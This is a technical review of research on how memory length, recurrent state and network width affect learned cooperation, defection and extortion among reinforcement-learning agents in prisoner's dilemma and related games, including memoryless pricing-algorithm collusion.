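Counting strategies gain some options and lose others when their memory grows. A strategy that reacts to sequences can ignore the older move, so it can still play tit-for-tat with two rounds of memory. A counting strategy must treat "cooperate, then defect" the same as "defect, then cooperate", so it can play tit-for-tat with one round of memory but not with two. The points on the flat curve for counting strategies therefore come from different sets of strategies, and the curve does not show what happens when an agent keeps its old options and gains new ones.

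These results come from evolutionary simulations and may not carry over to Q-learning. In the simulations, a new strategy is complete from the start and competes on its exact payoff. A Q-learner has to learn what to do after each history from sampled rewards, which becomes harder as the memory window grows.

### Training against fixed opponents

Fixed opponents let researchers test longer memory without a co-player that keeps changing. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, trained several kinds of strategy against a collection of more than 170 opponents. They trained most kinds with evolutionary search, but used particle swarm optimisation for tables of cooperation probabilities. This method moves candidate solutions through the space of possible settings towards the best ones found so far. They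 then entered the trained strategies in a tournament of 176 strategies, with 200 rounds per match and the usual payoffs, and repeated the tournament 50,000 times.

| Trained strategy | What it can use | Average points per round |
|---|---|---|
| Probability table | Last round | 2.901 |
| Probability table | Last round and opponent's first move | 2.912 |
| Probability table | Last two rounds and opponent's first two moves | 2.938 |
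| Finite automaton | 4 states | 2.910 |
| Finite automaton | 16 states | 2.952 |

More memory brought higher scores, but the gains were small. The largest probability table, with 64 entries, earned 1.3% more than the smallest, with four. The best strategy was a deterministic table that had the same inputs as the largest probability table and earned 2.955 points. A neural network with five hidden units earned 2.912, although its inputs included running totals of both players' moves since the start of the match.

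Even the smallest table learned to reciprocate. It always cooperates after mutual cooperation, and it cooperates with probability 0.52 after it cooperated and the opponent defected. It cooperates with probability 0.12 after mutual defection, and never after it defected and the opponent cooperated. Harper and colleagues got grim trigger when they trained a deterministic table on the last round alone.

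The opponent's opening moves are also a form of memory, because the agent can see them throughout the match and they can help it recognise which kind of opponent it faces. Harper and colleagues found that tables with access to these moves generally did better than tables without it. This fits the earlier argument that an agent benefits from longer memory when it meets several co-players. It also means that the gain in the third row cannot be attributed to the second-last round alone.

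The ranking of the automata reversed when each move had a 5% chance of flipping. The 4-state automaton then earned 2.393 points per round and the 16-state automaton 2.375, though neither had trained with noise. A 16-state automaton that had trained with noise earned 2.515. Training with noise therefore made a difference of 0.14 points, compared with 0.02 for size.

Harper and colleagues did not look for the smallest sufficient memory or network, and they note that smaller ones may do as well. Training left two states of the 16-state automaton unused. Each row of the table gives the tournament score of one trained strategy. Repeating the tournament 50,000 times averages out luck during play but does not show how much the score would vary between training runs. A difference as small as 0.01 points could be due more to that variation than to memory.

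### The zero-memory control

A memory sweep should include an agent that sees no past rounds. This agent cannot reciprocate, so any cooperation it reaches must have another cause. Without this control, an experimenter who finds cooperation among agents that see one, two and three past rounds cannot tell how much of it depends on memory.

Much of the evidence on memoryless agents comes from research on pricing algorithms. Two firms that sell the same product face a social dilemma, because each gains by undercutting the other but both earn more if prices stay high. Economists call it collusion when the firms keep prices high, and they usually explain it by saying that each firm expects the other to punish a price cut. Memoryless Q-learners can't punish a price cut because they don't see past prices, but they can still keep prices high.

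The prisoner's dilemma shows how this can happen. Suppose two memoryless agents have settled on cooperation, with the usual payoffs, a discount factor of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1. Each agent's estimate for cooperation is then 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, and we assume that earlier rounds of mutual defection have left its estimate for defection at 20. If one agent now tries defection, it earns 5 and expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from later rounds, for a total of 32. Its estimate for defection moves a tenth of the way from 20 to 32, reaching 21.2. This is still well below 30, so the agent goes back to cooperating.

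The estimate for defection passes 30 after 18 such tries, if the estimate for cooperation recovers between tries. An agent that tries defection once every 1,000 rounds would therefore cooperate for about 18,000 rounds, even though defecting would have earned a higher reward in every round. It keeps cooperating because of an outdated estimate, not the threat of punishment.

Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, study how long such outcomes last in a class of games that includes price competition and the prisoner's dilemma. Agents that never explore can remain at high prices forever. For agents that explore with a small constant probability, Xu and Zhao prove that only the competitive equilibrium survives in the long run as that probability approaches zero. In the prisoner's dilemma, this equilibrium is mutual defection. The proof does not cover exploration rules in which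 the probability of trying an action falls exponentially as its estimated value drops further below the best one, such as the rule that produced cooperation in all 50 of Waltman and Kaymak's runs.

Agents can take a very long time to reach equilibrium. In the pricing simulations, they undercut each other until low prices earn both of them less than they estimated, and then both jump back to higher prices. Each cycle lowers the estimates for some low prices and so brings the agents closer to equilibrium. But exploring a low price can raise its estimate again, because the update adds the discounted value of the best price to what the agent just earned. The time to reach equilibrium grows faster than exponentially with the discount factor. When Xu and Zhao stopped just one of the two agents from exploring unprofitable prices, the agents reached equilibrium in a manageable time.

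In the prisoner's dilemma, memoryless agents eventually defected even when the payoff for defecting alone was only 7% higher than the payoff for mutual cooperation. That run used a learning rate of 0.005 and an exploration rate of 0.00001. With more exploration and a limited number of rounds, the agents were often still cooperating at the end. A memoryless agent can therefore look cooperative or uncooperative depending on when the experimenter ends the run.

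Sensitivity to the discount factor is also not good evidence that an agent reciprocates. Reciprocal strategies are stable only at a high enough discount factor, but Xu and Zhao's memoryless agents also cooperated much less, over much of the range of payoffs tested, when the factor fell from 0.99 to 0.01. In the worked example, raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the estimate for cooperation by ten. If the starting estimate for defection is also ten times higher, the agent needs 38 tries instead of 18 to abandon cooperation.

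Changing the update rule is a more useful check. Under the changed rule, the agent updates its estimates for both actions after each round, using the payoff each would have earned against the co-player's actual move. Defection earns more in any single round whatever the co-player does, so its estimate ends up higher and the agent defects. Xu and Zhao prove that with this rule their agents reach the competitive equilibrium without exploration. If a memoryless agent stops cooperating after this change, the original update rule was responsible for the cooperation.

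### From no memory to one round

Adding memory to such agents can reduce cooperation. Xu, Zhang and Zhao (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Data and Competition*, simulate two firms that sort customers into groups and set a price for each group. Customers arrive one at a time, and the standard Q-learner sees only the current customer's group. In a variant, it also sees both firms' previous prices and the previous customer's group. The firms colluded much less in this variant than without memory.

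The agents with memory could still have reached high prices by ignoring it and playing as before. One possible reason for the decline is the size of the table. With two customer groups and ten possible prices, a memoryless agent has two rows of estimates. An agent with one period of memory has 400, one for each combination of the current group, the previous group and the two previous prices. The accidental collusion of memoryless agents depends on a few estimates that both agents update constantly, and it may break down when the same experience is spread across so many rows.

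A second period of memory would enlarge the table again. Even with a single customer group, an agent choosing among ten prices has 10 estimates to learn with no memory, 1,000 with one period of memory and 100,000 with two. As memory lengthens, pricing agents therefore run short of visits to each table entry much sooner than agents in the prisoner's dilemma, which have only two actions.

Collusion can fall without reciprocity falling. Xu and Zhao describe work by Calvano and colleagues (2020) in which Q-learners that saw past prices learned strategies similar to grim trigger. If some agents with memory learn to punish price cuts while others lose the accidental collusion seen in memoryless agents, average prices could fall as reciprocity rises. A sweep that recorded only prices would miss that rise and give a misleading picture of memory's effect.

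To tell the two apart, an experimenter can stop the learning, force one agent to cut its price for a single period, and watch how the other responds. A memoryless agent will charge the same price as before, while an agent that has learned to reciprocate should cut its own price. The experimenter can then check whether it returns to the high price in the following periods.

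## Experiments on recurrent memory and long context

Recurrent memory helps an agent only after the agent has learned what to store in it. In several experiments, agents with the same recurrent network cooperated or defected depending on how researchers trained them, so a shortage of memory cannot explain the defection.

### How a network stores a co-player's behaviour

A recurrent network combines its previous state with the newest input. In a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common design, each value h in the state changes by the rule

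h ← (1 − z)h + zc

where c is a new candidate value and the gate z is a number between 0 and 1. The network computes both from the latest input and the previous state. If z stays at 0.05 and c is the co-player's last move (1 for cooperation, 0 for defection), h becomes a running average of how often the co-player cooperates.

The agent needs at least two such averages to tell whether its co-player reciprocates, one that it updates only after cooperating and one that it updates only after defecting. Four averages, one for each outcome of the previous round, describe any memory-one co-player apart from its opening move. A few units can hold all four, and with more units the number of rounds limits what the agent can know. If each outcome occurs 25 times in 100 rounds, an estimated probability has a standard error of up to 0.1, however large the agent's state is.

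An attention-based network, the design behind most language models, keeps a separate record of each past round. To choose a move, it compares the current situation with every record and averages the records, giving the closest matches the most weight. If both players have just cooperated, for example, it can look up what the co-player did after earlier rounds of mutual cooperation. It does not have to compress the past in advance, but it adds a record every round and cannot use rounds outside its context window.

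The size of a recurrent network's state is a poor measure of its span, which is how far back the network still holds information. If the update gate z averages 0.1, less than 0.003% of an old value survives 100 further rounds, compared with 37% if z averages 0.01. Adding units with the same gates does not lengthen the span.

Resets also limit how far back an agent can remember. Experimenters often divide play into episodes and clear the recurrent state at the start of each one, so even a network with thousands of units remembers nothing from the previous episode. If the state carries over, the agent can compare its co-player's behaviour across episodes and detect that the co-player is learning.

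Carrying the state over from one episode to the next helps little if the training span covers only one episode, because giving up a point now to make the co-player more cooperative in the next episode then counts only as a loss.

### Removing memory across episodes

Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, trained an agent called Shaper to influence a co-player that is also learning. Shaper is a single recurrent network with 16 to 32 units, depending on the game. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, it plays 100 episodes of 100 rounds and keeps its state throughout, while the co-player updates its policy after every episode. Khan and colleagues trained Shaper with evolution strategies, a method that tries random changes to the weights and moves towards those that score well. The score was the total payoff over all 100 episodes, so the memory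 and the training signal both spanned 10,000 rounds.

Each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. Cooperating therefore always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, so the average payoffs determine both cooperation rates. If the agent cooperates at rate p and the co-player at rate q, the agent averages −2 − p + 2q and the co-player averages −2 − q + 2p.

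The table shows this for Shaper and two earlier agents with the same aim. Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS) uses one recurrent network for memory within an episode and another for memory across episodes. The Good Shepherd is a feed-forward network with no recurrent state and sees only the last round.

| Agent | Agent's payoff | Learner's payoff | Agent's cooperation rate | Learner's cooperation rate |
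|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper | −0.1 | −2.8 | 10% | 100% |
| M-FOS | −0.6 | −2.3 | 27% | 83% |
| Good Shepherd | −1.0 | −1.3 | 80% | 90% |
| Another ordinary learner | −2.0 | −2.0 | 0% | 0% |

The agent with the least memory cooperated most among the three that shape their co-player. Shaper used its longer memory to exploit the learner, which earned −2.8 even though it could have guaranteed itself −2 by always defecting. This exploitation is very different from mutual reciprocity, but a sweep that recorded only the learner's cooperation rate would make Shaper look like the most successful partner.

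To test the value of memory across episodes, Khan and colleagues stopped the co-player's learning after two episodes. From then on, an agent does best by exploiting the co-player's final policy. Shaper earned −0.8 and its co-player −2.0. Without memory across episodes, the payoffs were −1.25 and −1.75.

By the same calculation, the agent's own cooperation rate barely changed (40% with the memory and 42% without), while the co-player's fell from 80% with the memory to 58% without it. The memory mainly affected how much the agent could gain from its co-player. With it, Shaper switched to defection against co-players that had settled on defection and exploited those that had settled on cooperation.

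It is unclear which agent Shaper was compared with. Khan and colleagues call it Shaper without memory across episodes when they report the payoffs, but their description of the test and their graphs use the Good Shepherd. If the payoffs also come from the Good Shepherd, Shaper was compared with an agent that has no recurrent memory at all and a network of 416 parameters instead of 1,104.

A second test used matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. One player wins a point from the other if the choices match, and loses a point if they differ. The players can't gain anything by cooperating, so the game tests only whether an agent can work out what its co-player is doing.

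| Rounds per episode | Shaper's payoff per round | Payoff with a memory component removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The published table labels the weaker agent as lacking "history", Khan and colleagues' term for memory within an episode. But in their account of the method, their discussion of the results and the caption to the training curves, they write that they removed memory across episodes by clearing the state between them. The results fit this second description. Two rounds reveal almost nothing about the co-player's current policy, so an agent in a two-round episode needs information from earlier episodes. In a 100-round episode, it can learn the policy from the early rounds and exploit it in the rest.

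An experimenter who ran only the longer version would have concluded that memory across episodes was useless. The useful span of memory depends on how many rounds an agent needs to recognise its co-player's policy, which may be more or fewer than an episode contains.

### When the current state reveals past actions

In some games an agent can respond to past behaviour without remembering it. In Coins, two players move around a small grid with coins in each player's colour. A player earns 1 point for collecting any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Researchers often use Coins as a more complex version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which taking the other player's coins counts as defection.

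Khan and colleagues found that the Good Shepherd did about as well as Shaper in this game, scoring 5.4 points per episode compared with 4.6 for Shaper. The Good Shepherd has no recurrent memory, so it should be unable to punish a defection it no longer sees. But the layout of the grid often shows that a defection has just happened. When a player collects a coin, a new one appears at a random location. If both players and a coin are on the same square, the players have almost certainly just gone for the same coin and a new one has appeared underneath them, so one of them must have taken a coin of the other's colour. The only other explanation is that both players and the coin started on that square, which happens in 0.12% of episodes.

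The grid thus carries information about past play, like the agent's own last move in grim trigger, which shows whether punishment has already begun. A memory sweep on Coins could produce a flat curve because agents of every memory size can read the relevant past from the current state. That curve would not show how much memory agents need to reciprocate when the state lacks this information.

Another weakness of Coins as a test is that a trained agent can collect all the coins before a beginner reaches them, which stops the beginner from learning anything. The trained agent's high score then reflects speed, not a strategy for influencing the other player.

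Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, trained recurrent agents with an extra reward for returning benefits and harms. The reward depends on a running balance of how much each player has helped or hurt the other. In the Coins game, pairs of these agents learned to collect their own coins and earned about 8 points per 32 steps. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that Coins does not require history, so the result does not show whether the agents needed their recurrent memory.

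Khan and colleagues also used a game that hides more of the past. On an 8 × 8 grid, each player collects "cooperate" and "defect" coins, and the mix determines how likely that player is to cooperate when the two interact. After an interaction, each player sees the other's collection for five steps. They then restart in new positions with no coins, so nothing on the grid shows what either player did. Khan and colleagues randomised the coin positions in each episode because they had found evidence that agents could otherwise solve the game without memory.

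| Agent | Agent's points per episode | Learner's points per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Shaper | 22.4 | 21.5 |
| M-FOS | 15.5 | 23.9 |
| Good Shepherd | 16.2 | 24.4 |
| Another ordinary learner | 5.6 | 5.6 |

Memory alone may not explain why Shaper earned more than the Good Shepherd, which has no recurrent memory. M-FOS has recurrent memory within and across episodes, yet it earned slightly less than the Good Shepherd. It also has more parameters than Shaper, about 29,000 against 22,000. Khan and colleagues suggest that M-FOS can represent equally good policies but that its more complicated design makes them harder for evolution strategies to find. On that account, M-FOS did worse than Shaper because the larger network was harder to train.

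### The same memory with different gradient estimates

Policy-gradient learners can also fail to use a long memory because their training misestimates the value of influencing a co-player. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) compares several learning rules on the same architecture, a small version of Hawk with a width of 32. Hawk is a recurrent network designed for long sequences. The agent plays 20 episodes of 10 rounds and keeps its state for all 200 rounds.

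In three quarters of its games, the agent meets a "naive" learner that treats its co-players as fixed. The naive learner has the same architecture, but it remembers only the current episode and updates its weights after each one. In the remaining games, the agent meets another long-memory agent. The agent's input does not indicate which kind of co-player it faces.

Each naive learner plays 16 games in parallel and learns from all of them together. A move in one game therefore slightly changes the learner's behaviour in all 16 games from the next episode onwards. Suppose that cooperating now costs the agent 1 point in the current game but later brings it an extra 0.1 points in each of the 16. The learning rules value this move differently:

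| Learning rule | Current cost counted | Later gain counted | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| COALA-PG | 1 | 16 × 0.1 = 1.6 | +0.6 |
| M-FOS rule | 1 | average of 0.1 | −0.9 |
| Each game treated separately | 1 | 0.1 from one game | −0.9 |

COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients) is Meulemans and colleagues' rule. It multiplies all the values by a common factor, omitted here, that does not affect their signs. The other two rules give the later gain a sixteenth of its proper weight and so discourage a move that would be beneficial overall. The error grows with batch size.

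The results over five seeds matched this analysis. Agents trained with COALA-PG cooperated with one another and extorted the naive learners. Extortion means cooperating just often enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the co-player, while keeping the larger share of the gains. The whole group defected under either of the other two rules. State size and memory span were the same under all three rules.

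LOLA-DICE, an older method that calculates how the agent's behaviour changes the co-player's next updates, also produced cooperation. Unlike COALA-PG, it needs access to the co-player's parameters. More than one method can therefore make the network's memory useful, and an experimenter who had tried only the M-FOS rule might have concluded that a width of 32 was too small.

When Meulemans and colleagues removed the naive learners, agents trained with COALA-PG defected too, so a good gradient estimate was not enough by itself to produce cooperation. Their explanation is that an agent can earn more by teaching naive learners to cooperate than by always defecting, which leads it towards extortion. When two extortionate agents meet, each makes cooperation profitable for the other, and both become more cooperative.

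Meulemans and colleagues found the same pattern in much smaller memory-one agents, which consist of five numbers: the probability of opening with cooperation and the probabilities of cooperating after each of the four outcomes of the previous round. Trained with exact gradients, these agents cooperated in mixed groups and defected in groups without naive learners. A long memory lets an agent distinguish its co-players during play, but the agents did not need one to cooperate with each other.

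The five-number agents also show the effect of training span on its own, because their memory always covered one round. Trained with LOLA-DICE, they learned to cooperate when they looked ahead over a few of the co-player's updates, but with 20 updates they earned much less because each tried to extort the other. Someone who lengthened memory and training span together could easily attribute such a drop to memory.

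### The same memory with different co-players

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, kept the network the same and changed its training opponents. Their agents use a GRU with 128 units and play a 100-round prisoner's dilemma, remembering the whole game. In half of the games, an agent plays another learning agent, and in the other half it plays a fixed memory-one opponent with five random cooperation probabilities. The agent has to infer from play which kind of opponent it faces.

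Weis and colleagues trained some agents with advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard policy-gradient method, and others with predictive policy improvement (PPI). In PPI, the network learns to predict the course of the game, simulates 15 rounds ahead and favours moves that lead to higher predicted rewards. They ran each condition with ten random seeds.

| Training condition | Outcome between learning agents |
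|---|---|
| Learning agents and random fixed opponents | Cooperation |
| Learning agents only | Defection |
| Both kinds of opponent, with their identity given | Defection |

Both methods had the same outcomes. The second row is easier to interpret for A2C, because Weis and colleagues also changed the initial training games for PPI. The A2C result shows that removing the random opponents is enough to cause defection, even though the network has as much memory as before.

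The third row is more surprising, since the agents receive extra information. This extra input lists a fixed opponent's cooperation probabilities, but is all zeros for a learning agent. An agent can therefore tell when it is facing another learner and follow a separate policy for that case, so that its experience with the random opponents no longer affects how it treats learners. This puts it in much the same position as an agent that meets only learners.

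To find out why inference leads to cooperation, Weis and colleagues split the training into stages. They first trained a PPI agent only against random fixed opponents, and it learned to recognise an opponent's strategy and play the best reply within a single game. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, because the frozen agent accepted unfavourable terms as long as cooperating was still its best reply. Finally, they trained two extortionate agents against each other, and both moved towards cooperation.

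With A2C, the last stage was unstable. Pairs of agents first moved towards cooperation, but some later returned to defection, depending on the seed. The architecture could evidently support cooperation in these pairs, because they had begun to cooperate.

Some evidence also suggests that the cooperation was conditional. Partway through training in the mixed group, agents defected often once they had identified a fixed opponent whose play was nothing like tit-for-tat, while cooperation with other learners rose during the game. This is closer to reciprocity than Shaper's treatment of its co-player, although Weis and colleagues do not report how trained agents respond to an isolated defection.

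The game's fixed length would be a problem for a sweep over the size of this GRU. Weis and colleagues consider 100 rounds long enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no known end, but a larger or better-trained network might learn to count the rounds. Cooperation could then fall with size even if larger agents were better at recognising their co-players.

### Available memory and used memory

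A network may have a large recurrent state but make little use of it. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, using a game where four agents try to predict one another's actions. Each agent sees only its two neighbours' previous actions, then chooses an action and predicts what the others will do. All agents share a reward for accurate predictions, so the game is not a social dilemma.

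Tessera and colleagues compared GRU agents with 128 units to feed-forward agents, and trained a "blind" version of each that received no observations. After training, they replaced two of the four agents with partners that followed fixed patterns.

| Agent | Score with training partners | Score with two fixed partners |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Feed-forward | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Recurrent, blind | 8.94 | 4.57 |
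| Feed-forward, blind | 9.23 | 4.62 |

The blind agents did almost as well as the others because all four had settled on predictable action patterns during training, so they did not need to observe their partners. This convention broke down with fixed partners, and the recurrent agents lost about half their score even though they had the memory to track their partners' actions.

Tessera and colleagues next trained agents from scratch with two partners that repeated their actions in cycles. The cycles started at a random point in each episode, so a fixed convention could not predict them. Recurrent agents learned to identify the cycle and predict what came next, while feed-forward agents did worse and blind agents failed. The earlier drop therefore did not come from a lack of capacity, since the same kind of recurrent network that had ignored its memory in the earlier task relied on it here.

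Memory can also go unused in a social dilemma. Two agents that always cooperate with each other, or always defect, have no need to consult their memory, so enlarging it will not change their behaviour, and a plot of their behaviour against memory size would be flat.

Tessera and colleagues measured how much agents used their recurrent state by calculating the mutual information between that state and the agents' actions. Mutual information is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It was low when the agents relied on conventions and clearly higher when they had to track the cyclic partners.

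However, high mutual information between an agent's recurrent state and its actions does not prove that the agent needs its memory. This mutual information was about 32% of its maximum in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and about 33% in SMAX, a combat game. Yet feed-forward agents nearly matched recurrent ones in Hanabi and did much worse than them in SMAX. A recurrent state also contains information about the current input, so it can be closely related to the agent's actions even when older information doesn't affect them. Training a feed-forward agent on the same task helps show whether memory is needed, as does erasing the recurrent state during play, a control discussed later.

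None of these experiments varies the size of the recurrent state in a social dilemma and reports cooperation at each size. Khan and colleagues tried network sizes of 8, 16 and 32 while tuning their agents but report only the settings that worked best. Comparing Meulemans and colleagues' network of width 32 with Weis and colleagues' 128 units would not isolate the effect of size, because the two experiments also differ in episode length, co-players and learning rule.

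Even varying the number of GRU units directly would change more than memory. A GRU with h units and five inputs has about 3h(h + 6) weights, so going from 8 units to 32 raises the number from 336 to 3,648, and the extra weights may also make training easier. An experimenter could instead give every agent 32 units and clear all but a chosen number of them after each round. All agents would then have layers of the same width, and only the amount of information they could carry forward would vary.

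## Experiments on network width and depth

Making a network wider can lead to more cooperation or more defection, depending on the game. Leibo and colleagues found both effects when they trained deep Q-networks of two widths in two video-like games.

In Gathering, two players collect apples on a grid. Each apple earns 1 point and grows back after a delay. Players can also fire a beam straight ahead, and a player that takes two hits drops out for a set number of frames. The shooter earns nothing for the hits but has the apples to itself until the other player returns. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When either wolf touches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, and the reward is higher if both wolves are within that distance.

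Leibo and colleagues treat aggression as defection in Gathering and hunting alone as defection in Wolfpack. They measure aggression as the number of beam shots per time step in which both players are present, and lone hunting as 2 minus the average number of wolves per capture, which equals the share of captures with only one wolf in range.

Each episode lasted 1,000 steps. Besides the number of hidden units (by default, two layers of 32), Leibo and colleagues varied the discount factor and the size of the store of past experience:

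| Change to the agent | Defection in Gathering | Defection in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| More hidden units | Rises | Falls |
| Larger store of experience | Falls | Falls |
| Higher discount factor | Rises | Rises |

The number of hidden units was the only factor that had opposite effects in the two games. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017) also reports that agents with the larger network were more aggressive in Gathering, regardless of how scarce the apples were.

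They attribute the difference to which behaviour is harder to learn in each game. In Gathering, an aggressive player has to aim at a moving opponent, while a peaceful one can collect apples and almost ignore the other player. In Wolfpack, hunting jointly is harder than hunting alone because a wolf has to keep track of its partner. On this account, the extra units help agents learn the harder behaviour, which is defection in Gathering and cooperation in Wolfpack.

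Training in Gathering fits this account. Differences in beam use appeared early, and when the rate changed with further training, it almost always rose. This is what we would expect if aggression takes longer to learn, although agents might also have aimed well from early on and learned only later that tagging increases their reward.

### Was the smaller network too small?

Leibo and colleagues write both that the harder behaviour needs a larger network to learn, which is a claim about learnability, and that the easier one needs less network capacity, which is a claim about capacity in the sense used here. Comparing two widths cannot distinguish between the two claims.

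In Wolfpack, agents that learned from a store of 1,000,000 steps of experience hunted together more than agents with the default store of 100,000. A larger store does not change what a network can represent, so the agents with the smaller store could have represented more joint hunting than they learned. This is slight evidence for learnability, though a narrower network might still have lacked the capacity.

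In Gathering, agents defected less with a larger store of experience and more with a larger network. Leibo and colleagues suggest that experience improves dodging more than aiming, so tagging becomes less successful.

Cooperative hunting may not need much capacity. Nagoya University's *Cooperative hunting requires less brainpower than previously thought* (2024) describes research led by Kazushi Tsutsui, which found that cooperative hunting can emerge from simple rules and experience. A simple rule can still be hard to learn, so the finding is better evidence that cooperative hunting needs little capacity than that it is easy to learn.

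In Wolfpack, one form of cooperation is for a wolf to find the prey and wait for its partner. With the default discount factor of 0.99 per step, waiting k steps pays if

joint reward × 0.99ᵏ > lone reward.

If the joint reward is twice the lone reward, the wolf should be willing to wait up to 68 steps. If it is only 1.2 times as large, the limit is 18 steps. These limits ignore the chance that the prey escapes and the time lost for the next hunt. Waiting is more worthwhile when the partner navigates the map faster. Agents with larger networks might therefore hunt together more because they navigate better, even if they are no better at coordinating.

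Agents with wider networks might also see better. The input is a colour image of 16 by 21 squares, or 1,008 numbers. If the layers are fully connected, the default network has 33,536 connection weights, and 96% of them link the image to the first hidden layer, so widening the network mainly enlarges the part that processes the image. As in other pixel-based sweeps, giving the agent the positions of the players, apples and prey directly would help to show whether vision was the difficult part.

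### What beam use and lone captures leave out

If larger networks are more aggressive because they aim better, the number of shots is an awkward measure. Suppose two agents attack constantly but differ in aim, and each removal lasts 25 steps:

| | Good aim | Poor aim |
|---|---|---|
| Shots needed for two hits | 2 | 6 |
| Steps with both players present | 20 | 60 |
| Shots per step (the published measure) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
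| Share of time the other player is out | 56% | 29% |

Both agents get the same score for aggression, although the first keeps its opponent out of the game almost twice as much. Measuring hits per shot would test the explanation more directly.

Neither game's measure captures reciprocity. The networks had no recurrent memory and saw only the current image. An agent could react to a beam in that image, but it could not distinguish an opponent that had attacked many times from one that never had, unless the image still showed a difference. Even if an agent learned to fire only when fired at, it would look less cooperative than an agent that never fired, because it used its beam.

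The effect of the discount factor also suggests that reciprocity did not cause the cooperation. A higher discount factor helps to sustain reciprocity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, but here it led to more defection. In Gathering, this is probably because tagging is rewarded only later, through extra apples.

More cooperation in Wolfpack also doesn't always mean that agents resisted a temptation to defect. Leibo and colleagues estimated the payoffs by pairing trained cooperators and defectors. Depending on the settings, the payoffs sometimes formed a prisoner's dilemma and sometimes a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, each player does best by cooperating if the other cooperates, so agents need to coordinate but have no reason to exploit a cooperative partner. Larger networks could do better in a stag hunt without being any better at sustaining cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma.

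### More consistent results with wider networks

Capacity is easier to check when the network has only a few possible inputs. In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) trained groups of five deep Q-learners on the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In some conditions, agents could punish their partner after each round. The punisher lost 10 points and the partner lost 3, but an agent that punished a defector got 12 points back, for a net gain of 2. Each agent used one network to play, another to decide whether to punish and, in some conditions, a third to choose partners by reputation. They ran each experiment 20 times, with 2,000 episodes of ten rounds.

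They compared networks with 64 and 128 units in a single hidden layer. When agents could punish only their own partners, the 95% confidence interval around the cooperation rate at the end of training was much wider with 64 units. This was true with and without partner choice. They used 128 units in their main experiments because the results were more consistent.

Without partner choice, the two widths can represent exactly the same strategies. The playing network has two inputs, the agent's last move p and its partner's last move q, coded as 0 for cooperation and 1 for defection. Three hidden ReLU units can compute p, q and ReLU(p + q − 1), which is 1 only after mutual defection. With weights u, v and w on these units and a bias b, the output is:

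| Last round | Output |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | b |
| Only the agent defected | b + u |
| Only the partner defected | b + v |
| Both defected | b + u + v + w |

The four outputs can take any values, because each row contains a number that the rows above it do not. The estimates for cooperation and defection each have their own weights, so three hidden units are enough to represent every possible pair of estimates. The punishment network also takes only two moves as input, so three units are enough there. A network with 64 units has more than 20 times as many as necessary. The wider interval must therefore come from training or from chance differences between the two sets of runs.

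A change in spread is different from a change in level. The invented results below have the same average cooperation rate over 20 runs:

| | Wider network | Narrower network |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation rate in each run | 75% in 10 runs, 85% in 10 | 100% in 16 runs, 0% in 4 |
| Average | 80% | 80% |
| 95% confidence interval | 78% to 82% | 61% to 99% |

In this example, extra width makes the outcome more predictable but does not raise the average. The best runs come from the narrower network and reach full cooperation, so that network has enough capacity to represent it. One such run is enough to show this. Four failures may just mean that training sometimes goes wrong.

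The same wide confidence interval for the average cooperation rate could come from a few complete failures or from moderate differences among all 20 runs. Plotting each run's cooperation rate would distinguish the two.

The learning settings may also favour one width. Dasgupta and Musolesi chose the settings by trying 100 random combinations and keeping the one with the highest average reward. If they did this with 128 units, the 64-unit network might have been more consistent with settings tuned for it.

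Extra width did not produce cooperation by itself. When Dasgupta and Musolesi removed punishment and partner choice, all agents ended up defecting, even though they could still respond to past moves and reputations. When agents got back only 7 points for punishing a defector, a net loss of 3, they did not learn to punish, and every population also failed to reach cooperation.

### Networks whose size evolves

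In *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012) let network size evolve in agents playing the iterated prisoner's dilemma and found that larger networks were associated with less cooperation. Each network received both players' payoffs from the last round and output a probability of cooperating. It could have up to 10 processing nodes and up to 10 memory nodes, each of which stored the previous value of one processing node. An individual without any of these nodes always repeated its first move.

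In each generation, all 50 individuals in a population played one another. Those with higher payoffs had more offspring on average, but every extra node carried a penalty. Mutations altered the weights and added or removed nodes. McNally and colleagues ran 10 simulations of 50,000 generations for the prisoner's dilemma and 10 for the snowdrift game. In the snowdrift game, a player still gains by defecting against a cooperator, but does better by cooperating against a defector.

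| | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs (T, R, P, S) | 7, 6, 2, 1 | 8, 5, 1, 2 |
| Rank correlation between network size and cooperation | −0.2333 | 0.0089 |
| Share of variation in ranks that this accounts for | 5% | less than 0.01% |
| Variance in cooperation with larger networks | Higher | Higher |

The temptation to defect was mild in this prisoner's dilemma. With these payoffs, tit-for-tat would be stable at any discount factor of at least 1/5, compared with 2/3 for the usual payoffs. A strong temptation to defect therefore does not explain why agents with larger networks cooperated less.

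The correlation of 0.0089 in the snowdrift game is statistically significant but too small to matter. A correlation of this size would be significant at the 5% level with about 48,000 independent observations. There are 500,000 observations if each generation counts as one, but successive generations are not independent, because each inherits its networks from the one before.

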